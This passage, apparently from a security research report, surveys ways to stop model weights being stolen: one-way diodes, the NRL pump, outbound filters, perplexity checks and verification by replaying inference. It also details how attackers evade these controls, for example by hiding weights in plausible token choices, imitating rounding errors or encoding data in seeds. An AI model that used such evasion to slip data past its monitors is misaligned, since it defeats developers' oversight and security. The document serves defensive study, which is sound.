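A cross-domain solution also controls what the data may contain, and it can allow traffic in both directions. Its filters might accept only messages in a set format. *Prevent Exfiltration*, a section of the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, reproduces guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that closely links preventing exfiltration to these systems. The techniques NIST lists include taking packet headers apart and rebuilding them, which can remove data hidden there. The US National Security Agency's "Raise the Bar" programme sets requirements for cross-domain solutions.

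Filters are more complicated than diodes, and a flaw in one can let forbidden data through. A developer can place a diode on each side of the filter, both pointing outward, so that nobody outside can attack the filter through the outbound path.

### Which way the diode should point

Owl describes its diodes as valves that let data "flow out, without a way back in". This protects a power plant, where the main danger is a hostile command from outside. An outbound diode on a system that holds model weights would give a thief a fast route out. The thief would have trouble controlling the theft from outside, but an insider or a program planted in advance might need no further instructions.

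A diode that protects weights has to let data in but not out. This suits an archive, where a developer stores spare copies and rarely reads them. It could also suit training, which takes in large amounts of text and code, but it would make the work more awkward. Engineers would have to monitor the training run on site or use a small outbound channel for measurements. Software installers normally request each package they need, but the diode would block those requests. Somebody outside would have to anticipate them or send in a copy of the whole package collection. The finished weights would also need a separate, authorised route to the servers that run the model.

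An inward diode can let malicious software in but prevents it from sending data back out, so an attacker can't see whether the software works or adjust it. The software could still sabotage a training run.

### A fast way in and a slow way out

The site in the earlier example receives 20 terabytes a day and sends one. Its inbound traffic averages 1.9 gigabits per second, so it might use a 10-gigabit link to handle busy periods. If that link worked in both directions, a thief could send a terabyte out through it in 13 minutes. With an inward diode, the developer can bring in prompts at full speed and send answers through a separate, slow connection with a cap and a filter.

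The diode also saves outbound capacity because no acknowledgements travel back through it. With TCP, 20 terabytes of incoming data a day would arrive in about 13 billion packets of 1,500 bytes. If the inner zone acknowledged every second packet with the minimum of 40 bytes, the acknowledgements would total 267 gigabytes a day. That is about three times the size of the site's answers after the 11-fold compression that Rinberg and colleagues measured.

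Most of these acknowledgements are unnecessary, because an answer shows that its prompt arrived. If no answer comes within a certain time, the outer zone can send the prompt again. The outer zone still lacks a warning to slow down when the inner zone is overloaded. Any such warning is a message from the protected side, and an intruder there could use it to leak data.

### The Navy's pump

In the 1990s, the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) worked on the very similar problem of copying data reliably from a less sensitive network into a secret one without letting secrets out. A one-way link was too unreliable, but sending acknowledgements back let a hostile program on the secret network send signals out by varying their timing.

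Suppose the program delays each acknowledgement by one millisecond to signal a 0 and by two to signal a 1. Every sequence that lasts *k* milliseconds ends with one of these delays, so the number of possible sequences is

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The leak is therefore log₂(1.618), or 0.69 bits per millisecond. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) gives the same figure for this example. Using more than two delays can raise the leak to at most one bit per millisecond. Sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals would close the channel, but the interval would have to allow for the slowest likely response, which would slow everything down.

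The laboratory's solution was a device called the pump, which Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, introduced. It sits between the networks and works as follows:

1. The less sensitive network sends a message to the pump, which stores it in a buffer with room for *n* messages.
2. The pump forwards stored messages to the secret network, measures how long each acknowledgement takes, and keeps a moving average of recent times.
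3. The pump sends its own acknowledgement to the original sender after a random delay whose average follows the moving average.

The moving average matches the sender's speed to the receiver's, so the buffer rarely fills. When the buffer is full, the sender has to wait until the secret network accepts a message, and a hostile program can choose that moment. The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the delays had a maximum, the program could send a clear signal by causing a longer one.

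To change the average noticeably, the program has to slow down or speed up many acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that this reduces the worst-case leak to less than 1/*n* of its original rate if the moving average covers at least *n* messages. With a buffer of 1,000 messages, a leak of one bit per millisecond becomes at most one bit per second.

### How firm the limit is

Kang and Moskowitz based this estimate on three ways of exploiting the pump. They expected no combination of the three to do much better, but they did not prove that no other method could. Ogurtsov and colleagues criticised this gap, pointing out that the moving average is a many-bit number that passes from the secret side to the other side with every packet, and that nobody had calculated exactly how much a program could send through it.

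They also built a pump and compared it with a simple store-and-forward relay. On computers with 66-megahertz processors, they calculated from their measurements that the relay could leak about 33 bits per second. The pump was 10 to 12% slower than the relay while a hostile program was signalling. This doesn't conflict with Kang and Moskowitz's claim of almost no loss of speed when no such program was present. The signal was still plainly visible in the pump's delays when the average covered only 30 packets, a deliberately low number.

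Their alternative, the quantized pump, has an exact limit. Every *T* seconds, the secret side passes one bit to the other side, which tells it to raise or lower the rate of acknowledgements by a fixed step. Nothing else passes, so the leak is exactly 1/*T* bits per second. The pump may have to store more data, because the rate changes slowly. The buffer needs at most

½ × (L/R + 1) × L × T,

where L is the sender's maximum rate and R is the size of the step. With a maximum of 100 kilobytes per second, steps of 10 and one bit every 10 seconds, this is 5.5 megabytes.

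The same design would work for the overload warning at the inference site. At a steady 20 terabytes a day, with ten steps and one bit every 10 seconds, the buffer would need about 13 gigabytes, which is inexpensive. The warning would leak about one kilobyte a day. Ogurtsov and colleagues acknowledge that the exact limit holds only if the two halves of the pump don't also share a processor or other equipment whose timing could reveal information.

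Implementation errors can undo the protection. A TCP receiver reports how much more data it can accept, and Ogurtsov and colleagues found that a careless way of setting this value could leak up to 16 bits per packet. If each of the 6.7 billion daily acknowledgements in the earlier example leaked 16 bits, a thief would receive 13 gigabytes a day, enough to steal a copy of weights compressed to 100 gigabytes in about a week.

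### Why leaks matter less for weights

The pump's designers recognised that a low rate doesn't protect a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that takes one unit of time to send the first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it can send a four-bit message without error in 15 units. They propose a "small message criterion", under which a designer also considers how long a message an intruder could get out, how quickly and how accurately. They write that capacity alone is adequate for very long files sent over a long period.

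At 0.69 bits per millisecond, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in less than half a second, while a terabyte of model weights takes about 365 years. However, a busy site could have many connections, and if 10,000 of them leaked at that rate, the terabyte would take 13 days. If the estimate by Kang and Moskowitz is right, pumps with buffers of 1,000 messages would extend this to at least 25 years.

A hostile program could also leak data by breaking connections, because the NRL Pump has to tell the sender when a connection goes down. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) describe this problem in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*. They imposed a minimum time before reconnection and logged connections that failed often, which leaves a leak of roughly one bit per connection in each interval. With 10,000 connections and an interval of one minute, about 1.8 megabytes a day could leak, which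 is negligible for weight theft.

The design report also explains why the laboratory built a small special-purpose device. In 20 years, developers had produced only a handful of highly secure general-purpose computers that could handle several levels of secrecy, and organisations rarely used them because they were expensive, inconvenient and out of date by the time they passed evaluation. The pump's confidentiality depends only on the pump, so engineers can change the proxies around it without weakening security. But even a simple device takes years to put into service. *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, traces more than a decade of work on the idea, and the device needed certification and accreditation before the US Defense Department could adopt it.

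A pump can protect the path into an inference service, but the service can't simply install one at its exit. The pump returns only acknowledgements, and Kang and colleagues restrict it to applications that need very little information back. A chatbot has to send its answers to the customer, and each answer contains thousands of bits that an intruder might manipulate, so the answers still need a cap and inspection.

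### Proposals for model weights

The draft SL5 standard puts weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that also hold every system with direct access to the weights. According to its section *Isolation of System Components*, the boundary has to let in code and allow use of the model through an API while keeping the weights inside. The draft's guidance on exfiltration relies on its hardware-enforced cap on outbound traffic, not a diode, and requires other controls where the models aren't much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

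The draft applies this design to a network with no outside connections. Another section, *Security Architecture Overview*, describes a network for developing, training and using models internally, so it doesn't show how to serve the public at SL5. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at that level. An inward diode with a slow exit is one possible answer, but a public service would still have to connect both paths to an outer zone that anyone on the internet can reach.

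Greenblatt's Redwood Research post remains the clearest proposal to put one-way links around weights. Manufacturers have a different use in mind. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* predicts that diodes will become standard components of AI systems within five years, but as a way to clean files before they reach a model. OPSWAT sells such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. A developer could use the same hardware to bring in prompts, provided the outbound path has its own limit.

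### Ways around the device

A diode controls only the link it is part of. If a technician connects a two-way cable beside it for maintenance and forgets to remove the cable, a thief can use it. A developer therefore has to check the whole boundary regularly, including backup links and the connections used to manage the equipment.

Strict limits also give staff a reason to carry data by hand. If a training run crashes behind a diode that only lets data in, the quickest way to get the crash report to an engineer elsewhere may be a portable drive, and that report could contain some or all of the weights. A small outbound channel for measurements and error messages would remove much of the temptation.

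## Inspecting outbound traffic for weights

A cap limits how many bytes leave a site, regardless of what they contain. To control the content, companies use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing data for material they want to keep inside. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's DLP system that checks prompts before they go to an outside AI provider. The system combines fixed pattern rules with a trained model that uses context, because the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the use, the software blocks the prompt, masks the sensitive part or replaces it with a realistic substitute.

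Model weights are harder to detect in outbound traffic. No single weight is worth protecting, so the inspection software has to recognise a fragment of a huge file, which a thief may have transformed before sending.

### What a device at the border can observe

Even when traffic is encrypted, a device at the network border can record where each connection goes, how much data it carries, when the packets leave and often which protocol they use. In *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks*, Muntaka, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on such records alone to detect traffic on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Packet timing and connection duration best identified I2P traffic. To separate file transfers from web browsing within it, the classifiers relied more on the number of bytes and the balance between outgoing and incoming traffic.

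To inspect the content of encrypted traffic, the developer has to decrypt it. A proxy at the border can decrypt the data, inspect it and send it to the destination over a new encrypted connection. The proxy then handles every customer's conversation in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers. A developer with separate inner and outer zones can instead inspect the data between them, before the outer zone encrypts the answers for customers.

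Decrypting the connection doesn't help if the intruder separately encrypted the weights before sending them. The developer doesn't have the intruder's key, so the inspection device finds only random-looking bytes.

### Looking for known files

The simplest test is to check each connection's destination. An inference server has little reason to contact anything except the gateway to the outer zone, so the device can refuse all other connections. At the gateway, it can also check that each message has the expected format, such as a request identifier followed by text.

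The device can also look for file signatures. Many file types start with a fixed sequence of bytes (a ZIP archive normally starts with the letters PK), and weight files often start with a list of the model's layers. This test detects a file copied unchanged, but it fails if the first few kilobytes are missing.

The developer can detect the rest of the file by fingerprinting it with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number that changes completely if one bit of the data changes. The developer can hash every 4-kilobyte block of the weights, store the hashes in a list, and compare hashes of outgoing data with it. A one-terabyte model has about 244 million blocks, and at 32 bytes per hash the list takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits in one server's memory. A match is almost certain proof of a leak, but compressing, encrypting or rounding the weights changes every block,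 so none of them match.

### The pattern in raw weights

Raw weights also have a statistical pattern that a device can recognise without any list. The exponent of a BFloat16 weight gives its rough size as a power of two, and the weights in a layer roughly follow a bell curve around zero. About 97.5% of values in such a curve lie between 1/32 and 4 standard deviations from zero. That range spans seven doublings, so about seven of the 256 possible exponents should account for nearly all the weights.

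In *ZipServ*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 3,875 weight matrices from four families of language models and found that seven consecutive exponents covered 97.1% of the weights on average. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) reports a similarly narrow range of exponents in image-generating and multimodal models.

A single packet is enough to reveal the pattern. A packet of 1,500 bytes holds 750 weights, and about 730 of them would have one of the seven common exponents. In random data, only about 20 of the 750 values would have one of those seven exponents.

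However, other numbers from neural networks look much like weights. *LCT* (2026) found uneven exponents in both a model's weights and the temporary values it computes as it runs. Some companies sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text for search software, and their customers' ordinary traffic could set off the alarm.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable data are. If p is the frequency of each symbol, the entropy in bits per symbol is

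H = −Σ p × log₂(p).

Suppose a file contains only the letters A, B, C and D. If half of them are A, a quarter are B, and C and D make up an eighth each, the entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

The entropy of a text written with four letters is at most 2 bits per letter, when all four are equally common, and falls to zero if every letter is A. A byte has 256 possible values, so its entropy lies between 0 and 8 bits.

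A BFloat16 weight carries 10.6 bits of information in two bytes, or 5.3 bits per byte. Lossless compression shrinks the file until each byte carries nearly 8 bits, so the common exponents no longer stand out. Encryption doesn't shrink the file, but it also hides the pattern, because a good cipher makes every byte value equally likely whatever the input.

Most compressed files, including harmless ones, have entropy similar to that of encrypted data. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, found this overlap in ZIP archives, JPEG images and MP3 audio. They trained a neural network to tell compressed fragments from encrypted ones, and it was about 82% accurate on 512-byte fragments and 92% on 8-kilobyte ones. On 2-kilobyte fragments of xz, a particularly effective compression format, neither the network nor the older tests did better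 than chance. *HEDGE* (2019) reports 69 to 95% accuracy for a combination of randomness tests, depending on packet size. De Gaspari and colleagues advise against blocking traffic automatically based on any single test of this kind. Even a perfect one would only separate compressed data from encrypted data, and stolen weights could be either.

A stricter device could reject everything that looks random. China's national firewall began blocking fully encrypted connections in November 2021, as Wu, Sippe and colleagues describe in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*. The firewall's rules would block about 0.6% of normal university connections, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (2016) cites a rate of 0.2% for an entropy test on campus traffic and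 leaves open whether that is low enough.

The rate could be far higher at an inference site, because images look random, and so do answers that the inner zone has compressed with a shared language model. A developer who compresses answers this way has to inspect the text after the outer zone decompresses it.

### Permitting only known formats

Permitting only a few known message formats is much easier for the developer than searching for forbidden content, because a search has to anticipate endless ways of encoding the weights. The device can accept a message only if the identifier is valid, the length is within the limit and the rest is text, then build a new message from those parts and discard everything else. Encrypted weights fail this check because they aren't text, even if the developer has never seen that kind of encryption. The format also limits how much data each message can hold.

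A thief can still turn the weights into permitted text. If the format is a list of token numbers, any list is valid. Random tokens carry about 17 bits each, so the thief loses no capacity. Rinberg and colleagues describe simple rules that flag long strings of digits and similar oddities, but these rules fail if the thief replaces numbers with words.

### The perplexity filter

Random words don't read like language, and a small language model can measure the difference. In his July 2024 post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Adam Karvonen, later one of Rinberg's co-authors, suggested running outgoing text through such a model and blocking or flagging any text to which it assigns too low a probability.

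The score is called perplexity. As in arithmetic coding, a token counts for more bits when the small model assigns it a lower probability. A text that averages b bits per token has a perplexity of 2^b. The conversations in the compression tests described earlier averaged about 1.4 bits per token, a perplexity of 2.6. For tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, no model can average less than 16.6 bits, a perplexity of 100,000.

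Karvonen noted that the small model can score answers after they have gone out, so customers don't have to wait. The filter then can't stop the first suspicious answers, but it can raise an alarm. He also thought the developer could let some data through unchecked. He estimated GPT-4's size at two terabytes, so copying it with an allowance of one gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days. If the developer let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, it would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

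He concluded that the filter could tolerate a very high rate of false alarms, but this depends on how much traffic the site sends. At a site that sends one terabyte a day, the daily allowance of 100 megabytes is 0.01% of the output, so the filter could wrongly flag only one answer in 10,000 before ordinary answers used up the allowance. Compressing the weights tenfold would also reduce the 20,000 days to 2,000.

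Fluent text can also carry hidden data. One commenter on Karvonen's post pointed out that an intruder who controls how the server picks tokens can encode any data in the choice between plausible words. The filter limits the amount, because text that averages at most b bits of surprise per token can hide at most b bits per token on average. But ordinary answers vary in surprise, so the developer has to set the threshold well above their average. A terabyte a day is 500 billion tokens. If the filter accepts up to 4 bits per token, a perplexity of 16, a thief using all of those tokens could send 250 gigabytes a day and copy out a one-terabyte model in four days.

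The commenter thought compression was strictly better than the filter. Text predictable enough to pass the filter is also easy to compress, so the developer can lower the physical cap. A cap on compressed traffic also limits the total sent, whereas the filter lets every answer carry as much as the threshold allows. With the 11-fold compression that Rinberg's group measured, the same site would send about 90 gigabytes a day.

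Karvonen replied that a developer could use both filtering and compression, filtering first. He thought the filter would be most useful against an intruder who controls only some of the machines. Some of his colleagues had hidden data in text from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found a major trade-off between how natural the text was and how much data it held, though he had no figures. He expected images and audio to be more difficult, and suggested compressing them with weak models that might also act as filters. Rinberg and colleagues treat perplexity filtering as a first defence that needs little compute, and add a stronger one that re-runs the model to check its answers.

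### How often detectors are wrong

Most published tests of detectors involve secrets other than model weights. In *SecretSifter*, Gorijala (2026) tested software that scans live web traffic for passwords, access keys and related identifiers. The software found 79.8% of 198 exposed values from one organisation's applications, and 86.8% of its reports were correct. Its combined score was the best of the ten systems compared. Gorijala both wrote the software and assembled the test set. The software relies on known formats and descriptive names near each value, which encrypted weights lack.

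*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's detection agent and judged 80.1% of them correct. The agent looks for attacks in general, and these grades can't show how many attacks it missed.

Muntaka and colleagues report a much lower false-alarm rate for their first classifier, which found 99.7% of I2P connections and wrongly flagged two out of 32,318 normal ones, about 62 per million. Their second classifier found 92.9% of the file transfers within I2P but also flagged 12.6% of web browsing. The traffic came from controlled experiments, and the researchers counted every file transfer as exfiltration, so the results measure how well the system recognises file transfers, not theft.

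Even 62 false alarms per million answers is a lot at an inference site. One terabyte a day amounts to 500 million answers of a thousand tokens each, so the detector would raise 31,000 false alarms a day. If each took an analyst five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 300 analysts, and on nearly every day there would be no theft for them to find. Reducing the number to 100 a day would require a detector that raises only one false alarm per five million answers. Security specialists call this the base-rate problem, because when an event is very rare, most alarms are false even if the detector seldom errs.

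At this error rate, automatic blocking is more practical than human review, because the 31,000 flagged answers are 0.006% of the total and customers can ask again. Karvonen suggested releasing flagged answers up to a daily limit of 100 megabytes, and these would total 62 megabytes. At the 0.2% rate from the campus test, flagged answers would total two gigabytes a day. A limit high enough to release them all would let a thief remove weights compressed to 100 gigabytes in 50 days.

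The base-rate problem is less severe for weights than for a stolen password, because weights are so large that the thief has to send many messages. Removing 100 gigabytes in 30 days takes at least 1.7 million answers a day. A detector that caught only 2% of them would raise about 33,000 extra alarms a day, roughly doubling the daily count. The developer could notice that increase without examining any single alarm. A thief who hides less data in each answer is harder to detect but has to use more answers.

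Combining weak evidence in this way can greatly reduce false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried an alarm that goes off at the first token it classes as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of harmless sequences of 250 answers. For the model with the lowest rate, 98.4%, this works out to a false alarm on only 1.6% of individual answers. Their own test adds up evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. It raised none in the harmless sequences, though it missed some of the slowest leaks. The 1% bound assumes that the prompts, model and serving software stay as they were during calibration, so a developer may have to recalibrate the test whenever one of them changes.

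## Re-running inference to find hidden data

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in answers that read normally. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to "big" and "large" as the next word. The server can send "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice who has an ordinary account and can calculate the same probabilities then turns the words back into bits.

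The thief can do this throughout an answer by decoding encrypted weights as if they were a compressed answer, using the model's own probabilities instead of a weaker model's. Each word then turns up about as often as in ordinary answers, so a perplexity filter has nothing to flag. The accomplice needs a model with nearly the same probabilities. In their 2025 paper on verifying inference, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the thief could get one by first stealing a small model and hiding pieces of a larger one in the small model's answers, or by distilling the large model on a narrow set of prompts.

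### How much an answer can hide

If the defender would accept N different answers to a prompt, the server can hide at most log₂(N) bits in the answer it sends. That is 10 bits with 1,024 acceptable answers and zero with only one.

The conversations in the compression tests averaged about 1.4 bits per token, so a site that sends 500 billion tokens (one terabyte) of similar text a day could hide nearly 90 gigabytes in it. Rinberg and colleagues say that known schemes come close to this limit, and they cite a 2002 proof that, if standard cryptography is sound, some scheme can evade any efficient test of the text and still carry a long message. A defender who looks only at the text therefore can't rule out hidden data, and has to reduce the number of acceptable answers.

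### Replaying the random draw

The server is supposed to pick each token using a pseudorandom number calculated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked. Suppose "big" covers the range from 0 to 0.5, "large" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "huge" from 0.8 to 1. If the number is 0.62, the server should send "large", and a server that sends "big" hasn't followed the procedure.

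Rinberg and colleagues use this in a system with five steps:

1. The API server logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of these records.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer together. The whole text already exists, so a single pass gives the probabilities at every position.
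4. It recreates the random draws from the seed and estimates how likely an uncompromised server was to send each token.
5. It flags tokens that were too unlikely, and the security team investigates serious discrepancies.

At each position, the verifier takes the words the customer received up to that point and checks only the next one. It doesn't write its own answer, because one different word could change everything after it.

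### Why uncompromised servers disagree

The small differences between machines that can garble compressed text also affect replays, even with the same seed. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of graphics processor and on how many requests it handles at once. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different part of the model.

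These errors rarely change the chosen token. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation and about 5% had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. In their replay experiments, about 2% of positions stayed uncertain.

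The verifier therefore has to allow for rounding. In the example with "big" and "large", suppose rounding typically shifts the boundaries by 0.01. A draw of 0.62 is 0.12 outside the range for "big", 12 times the typical shift, so rounding can't explain the wrong word. With a draw of 0.505, rounding would produce "big" about 31% of the time, so the verifier should accept that word.

Other software, including the widely used program vLLM, adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier can also recreate these random numbers, and it judges a wrong token by how far its total falls below the highest one.

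### What the experiments found

Rinberg and colleagues used four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters to generate answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They calculated an upper limit on the data that any method could hide, without simulating a thief, by counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position and converting the count into bits.

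Their likelihood estimate wrongly gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens from Qwen3-30B, so they added a second test based on the token's rank among the model's choices before the random draw. An unlikely token counts as "suspicious" if it ranks near the top (within the first eight in their main result) and as "dangerous" otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most log₂(8) = 3 bits, compared with about 17 for a token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary.

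On Qwen3-30B, less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained, or roughly 0.08 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of at least 200-fold, which would extend a one-day theft to more than 200 days. Their baseline is a thief who can send any tokens, including gibberish. Compared with hiding 1.4 bits per token in fluent text, the reduction is only about 17-fold. A developer also can't multiply the 200-fold slowdown by the 11-fold gain from text compression, because the two methods remove some of the same capacity.

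The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The rate is below 10⁻² (one token in a hundred) in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent (one in ten thousand) in the introduction. The results section shows the trade-off only as a curve, and the discussion calls the rate minimal, so the text doesn't show which rate is correct. If a site checked one answer in 10,000, or 50 million tokens a day, the lower rate would produce 5,000 false flags and the higher one 500,000.

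The 0.5% figure also depends on how often suspicious tokens appear. Rinberg and colleagues measured this figure on normal answers and kept only settings that labelled fewer than 0.5% of tokens suspicious. A thief could send far more suspicious tokens, each carrying up to 3 bits, so a developer has to count them as well as look for dangerous ones. Longer prompts weakened the check only slightly in tests with up to 12,000 tokens of input.

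### Faults and different hardware

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed the same scores in *DiFR* (2025) to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. They changed one setting at a time in three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and generated answers to 2,000 prompts. Using 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly distinguish Qwen3-30B at 16 bits per parameter from a 4-bit version.

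In one of the simulated faults, the server picked at random between the model's top two choices for one token in a hundred, ignoring their probabilities. A thief who controlled those picks could hide up to 0.01 bits per token. The usual average score missed this fault in Qwen3-30B when the normal answers came from several types of equipment. A score that gave more weight to rare, large deviations found it reliably from 10,000 tokens, about ten long answers. A thief who avoided picks that rounding can't explain would be harder to find, because the random fault includes many of them.

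The average score also worked much better when the verifier had the same type of processor and the same software as the server, detecting even the smallest faults in Qwen3-30B within a few thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also compared short summaries of the model's internal calculations, which revealed 4-bit storage from two tokens. But these summaries only show that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words, so they can't expose hidden data by themselves.

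### Three bounds on the leak

Rinberg and colleagues prove three bounds, which differ mainly in how much the thief and the accomplice know about the seed.

If both know it, they can work out which answers the verifier would accept and use the choice among them as a code. Suppose the verifier accepts answers with at most τ bits of surprise per token on average. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 2^(τ × length) answers can pass, and

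hidden bits ≤ τ × number of tokens.

They expect a skilled thief to get close to this limit.

The bound is tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Let p be the share of positions where rounding leaves a choice, and q the number of acceptable tokens at each. An answer can then carry only slightly more than

p × log₂(q) bits per token.

The rough estimates of p = 0.02 and q = 2 give 0.02 bits per token, or 1.25 gigabytes a day at the example site. The seed must be longer than the answer so that the server can't smuggle the seed out in the text. The random numbers for each token must depend on the words before it, and the server must have too little time to search for a version of the answer with unusually many free choices.

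The strictest design keeps the source of randomness on a trusted machine, which releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. The server therefore can't plan a message around which later tokens it will be free to choose. With the same estimates, the printed formula for this case gives 0.86 bits per token, which would mean this design leaks more than the previous one. The formula appears to treat every token the server can't choose as conveying the wrong bit. With two options, such a token conveys the right bit half the time by chance, and correcting for this lowers the bound to about 0.0003 bits per token.

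The values of p and q come from ordinary prompts. A thief could look for prompts that produce more near-ties, but Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much that would help.

### Thieves who imitate rounding errors

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built working attacks to test detection. In the simpler one, the server had access to the model's probabilities but not the random draws. It hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token by choosing between tokens with nearly equal probabilities. An alarm that responded only to dangerous tokens, as defined by Rinberg and colleagues, missed every simulated theft because the chosen tokens always ranked among the model's most likely options.

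Between 41% and 87% of normal answers contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Their own test therefore also measures the gap between the two highest totals. Where the gap was narrowest, 10% to 40% of normal tokens differed from the replay, but fewer than 0.1% did where it was widest, so a mismatch across a wide gap is much stronger evidence of tampering.

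For each of seven gap sizes, the test keeps a running total that starts at 1. After every answer it multiplies the total by

1 + λ × (A − r),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch across at least that gap and 0 if it doesn't, r is an upper estimate of how often this normally happens, and λ sets the size of the bet. If r is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and one without it halves the total. At the normal rate, these changes average out to no growth. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. It caught all the simpler attacks, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

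The second attack assumes that the server also knows the random draws. It sends the expected token almost everywhere and swaps it for the runner-up only when the two are nearly tied. Each cell in the table gives the hidden bits per token and the share of simulated thefts the test caught within 250 answers:

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
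| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, and their normal answers contained three to four times as many mismatches per token as those of the other models. This makes hidden data harder to detect, though Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show whether the architecture is the cause. If every answer from the example site leaked 0.03 bits per token, about 1.9 gigabytes would leave each day. Monitoring more than 250 answers might expose such a leak, but only if it caused more mismatches than the normal rate the test allows for.

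### What the defender has to trust

The intruder must not control the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes a method that hides data in the seed and then runs the model normally, so a replay with that seed would reveal nothing wrong. A receiver who knew the prompt could recover a 32-bit seed from 300 tokens in about 34 seconds on one graphics processor, with up to 100% accuracy depending on the model and the text. At the example site, 32 bits in each of 500 million answers would total 2 gigabytes a day, although decoding them all at that rate would take nearly 200,000 graphics processors. Rinberg and colleagues require a trusted random number generator and a limit on retries, since a server that can restart an answer until it draws a suitable seed is in effect choosing the seed. They also advise against letting customers set seeds.

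The log has to record what actually left the site. If the inference server kept the log, it could record a correct answer and send a different one, so the API server has to write the record as the message passes through. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing hashes of the records on several systems, which would make later changes detectable. They also require a matching request for every outgoing message, so that the inference server can't send unrequested messages.

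The thief also must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will check, or they could hide the data in the others. The scheme assumes that the thief has no covert channels.

Protecting the verifier is harder, because it needs a full copy of the weights and may share the inference servers' flaws. Rinberg and colleagues propose running a version of the code from before the break-in, or several verifiers managed by separate teams. Different hardware would reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but it would also increase the rounding differences in which a thief can hide data. The verifier needs little outbound capacity, though. At one byte each, results for 50,000 answers a day take up 50 kilobytes.

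Even with better equipment, the scheme would also miss weights that the model itself writes out as part of its normal operation, because the replay produces the same text and the answer passes.

### What checking costs

Checking a sample of answers takes little compute. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The verifier still has to recognise them, which may take many answers if each hides very little data.

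If only one answer in a million is affected, finding 100 affected answers with the same confidence requires checking about 125 million, a quarter of the example site's daily output. But even at 17 bits per token, the 500 affected answers the site produces each day, at a thousand tokens each, would carry only about a megabyte in total.

Checking every answer would take far more computation than checking a sample. A model reads existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it writes new text. At a site that reads 20 tokens for every one it writes, producing the answers takes as much computation as reading 23 to 30 tokens, and checking them means reading 21. Checking every answer would therefore add 70 to 91% to the computation, before any savings from repeated prompts. The developer could then hold back each answer until it passed and generate a new one if it failed. If the developer checked only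 a sample, the first stolen data would leave before it could restrict the accounts or isolate the machines involved.

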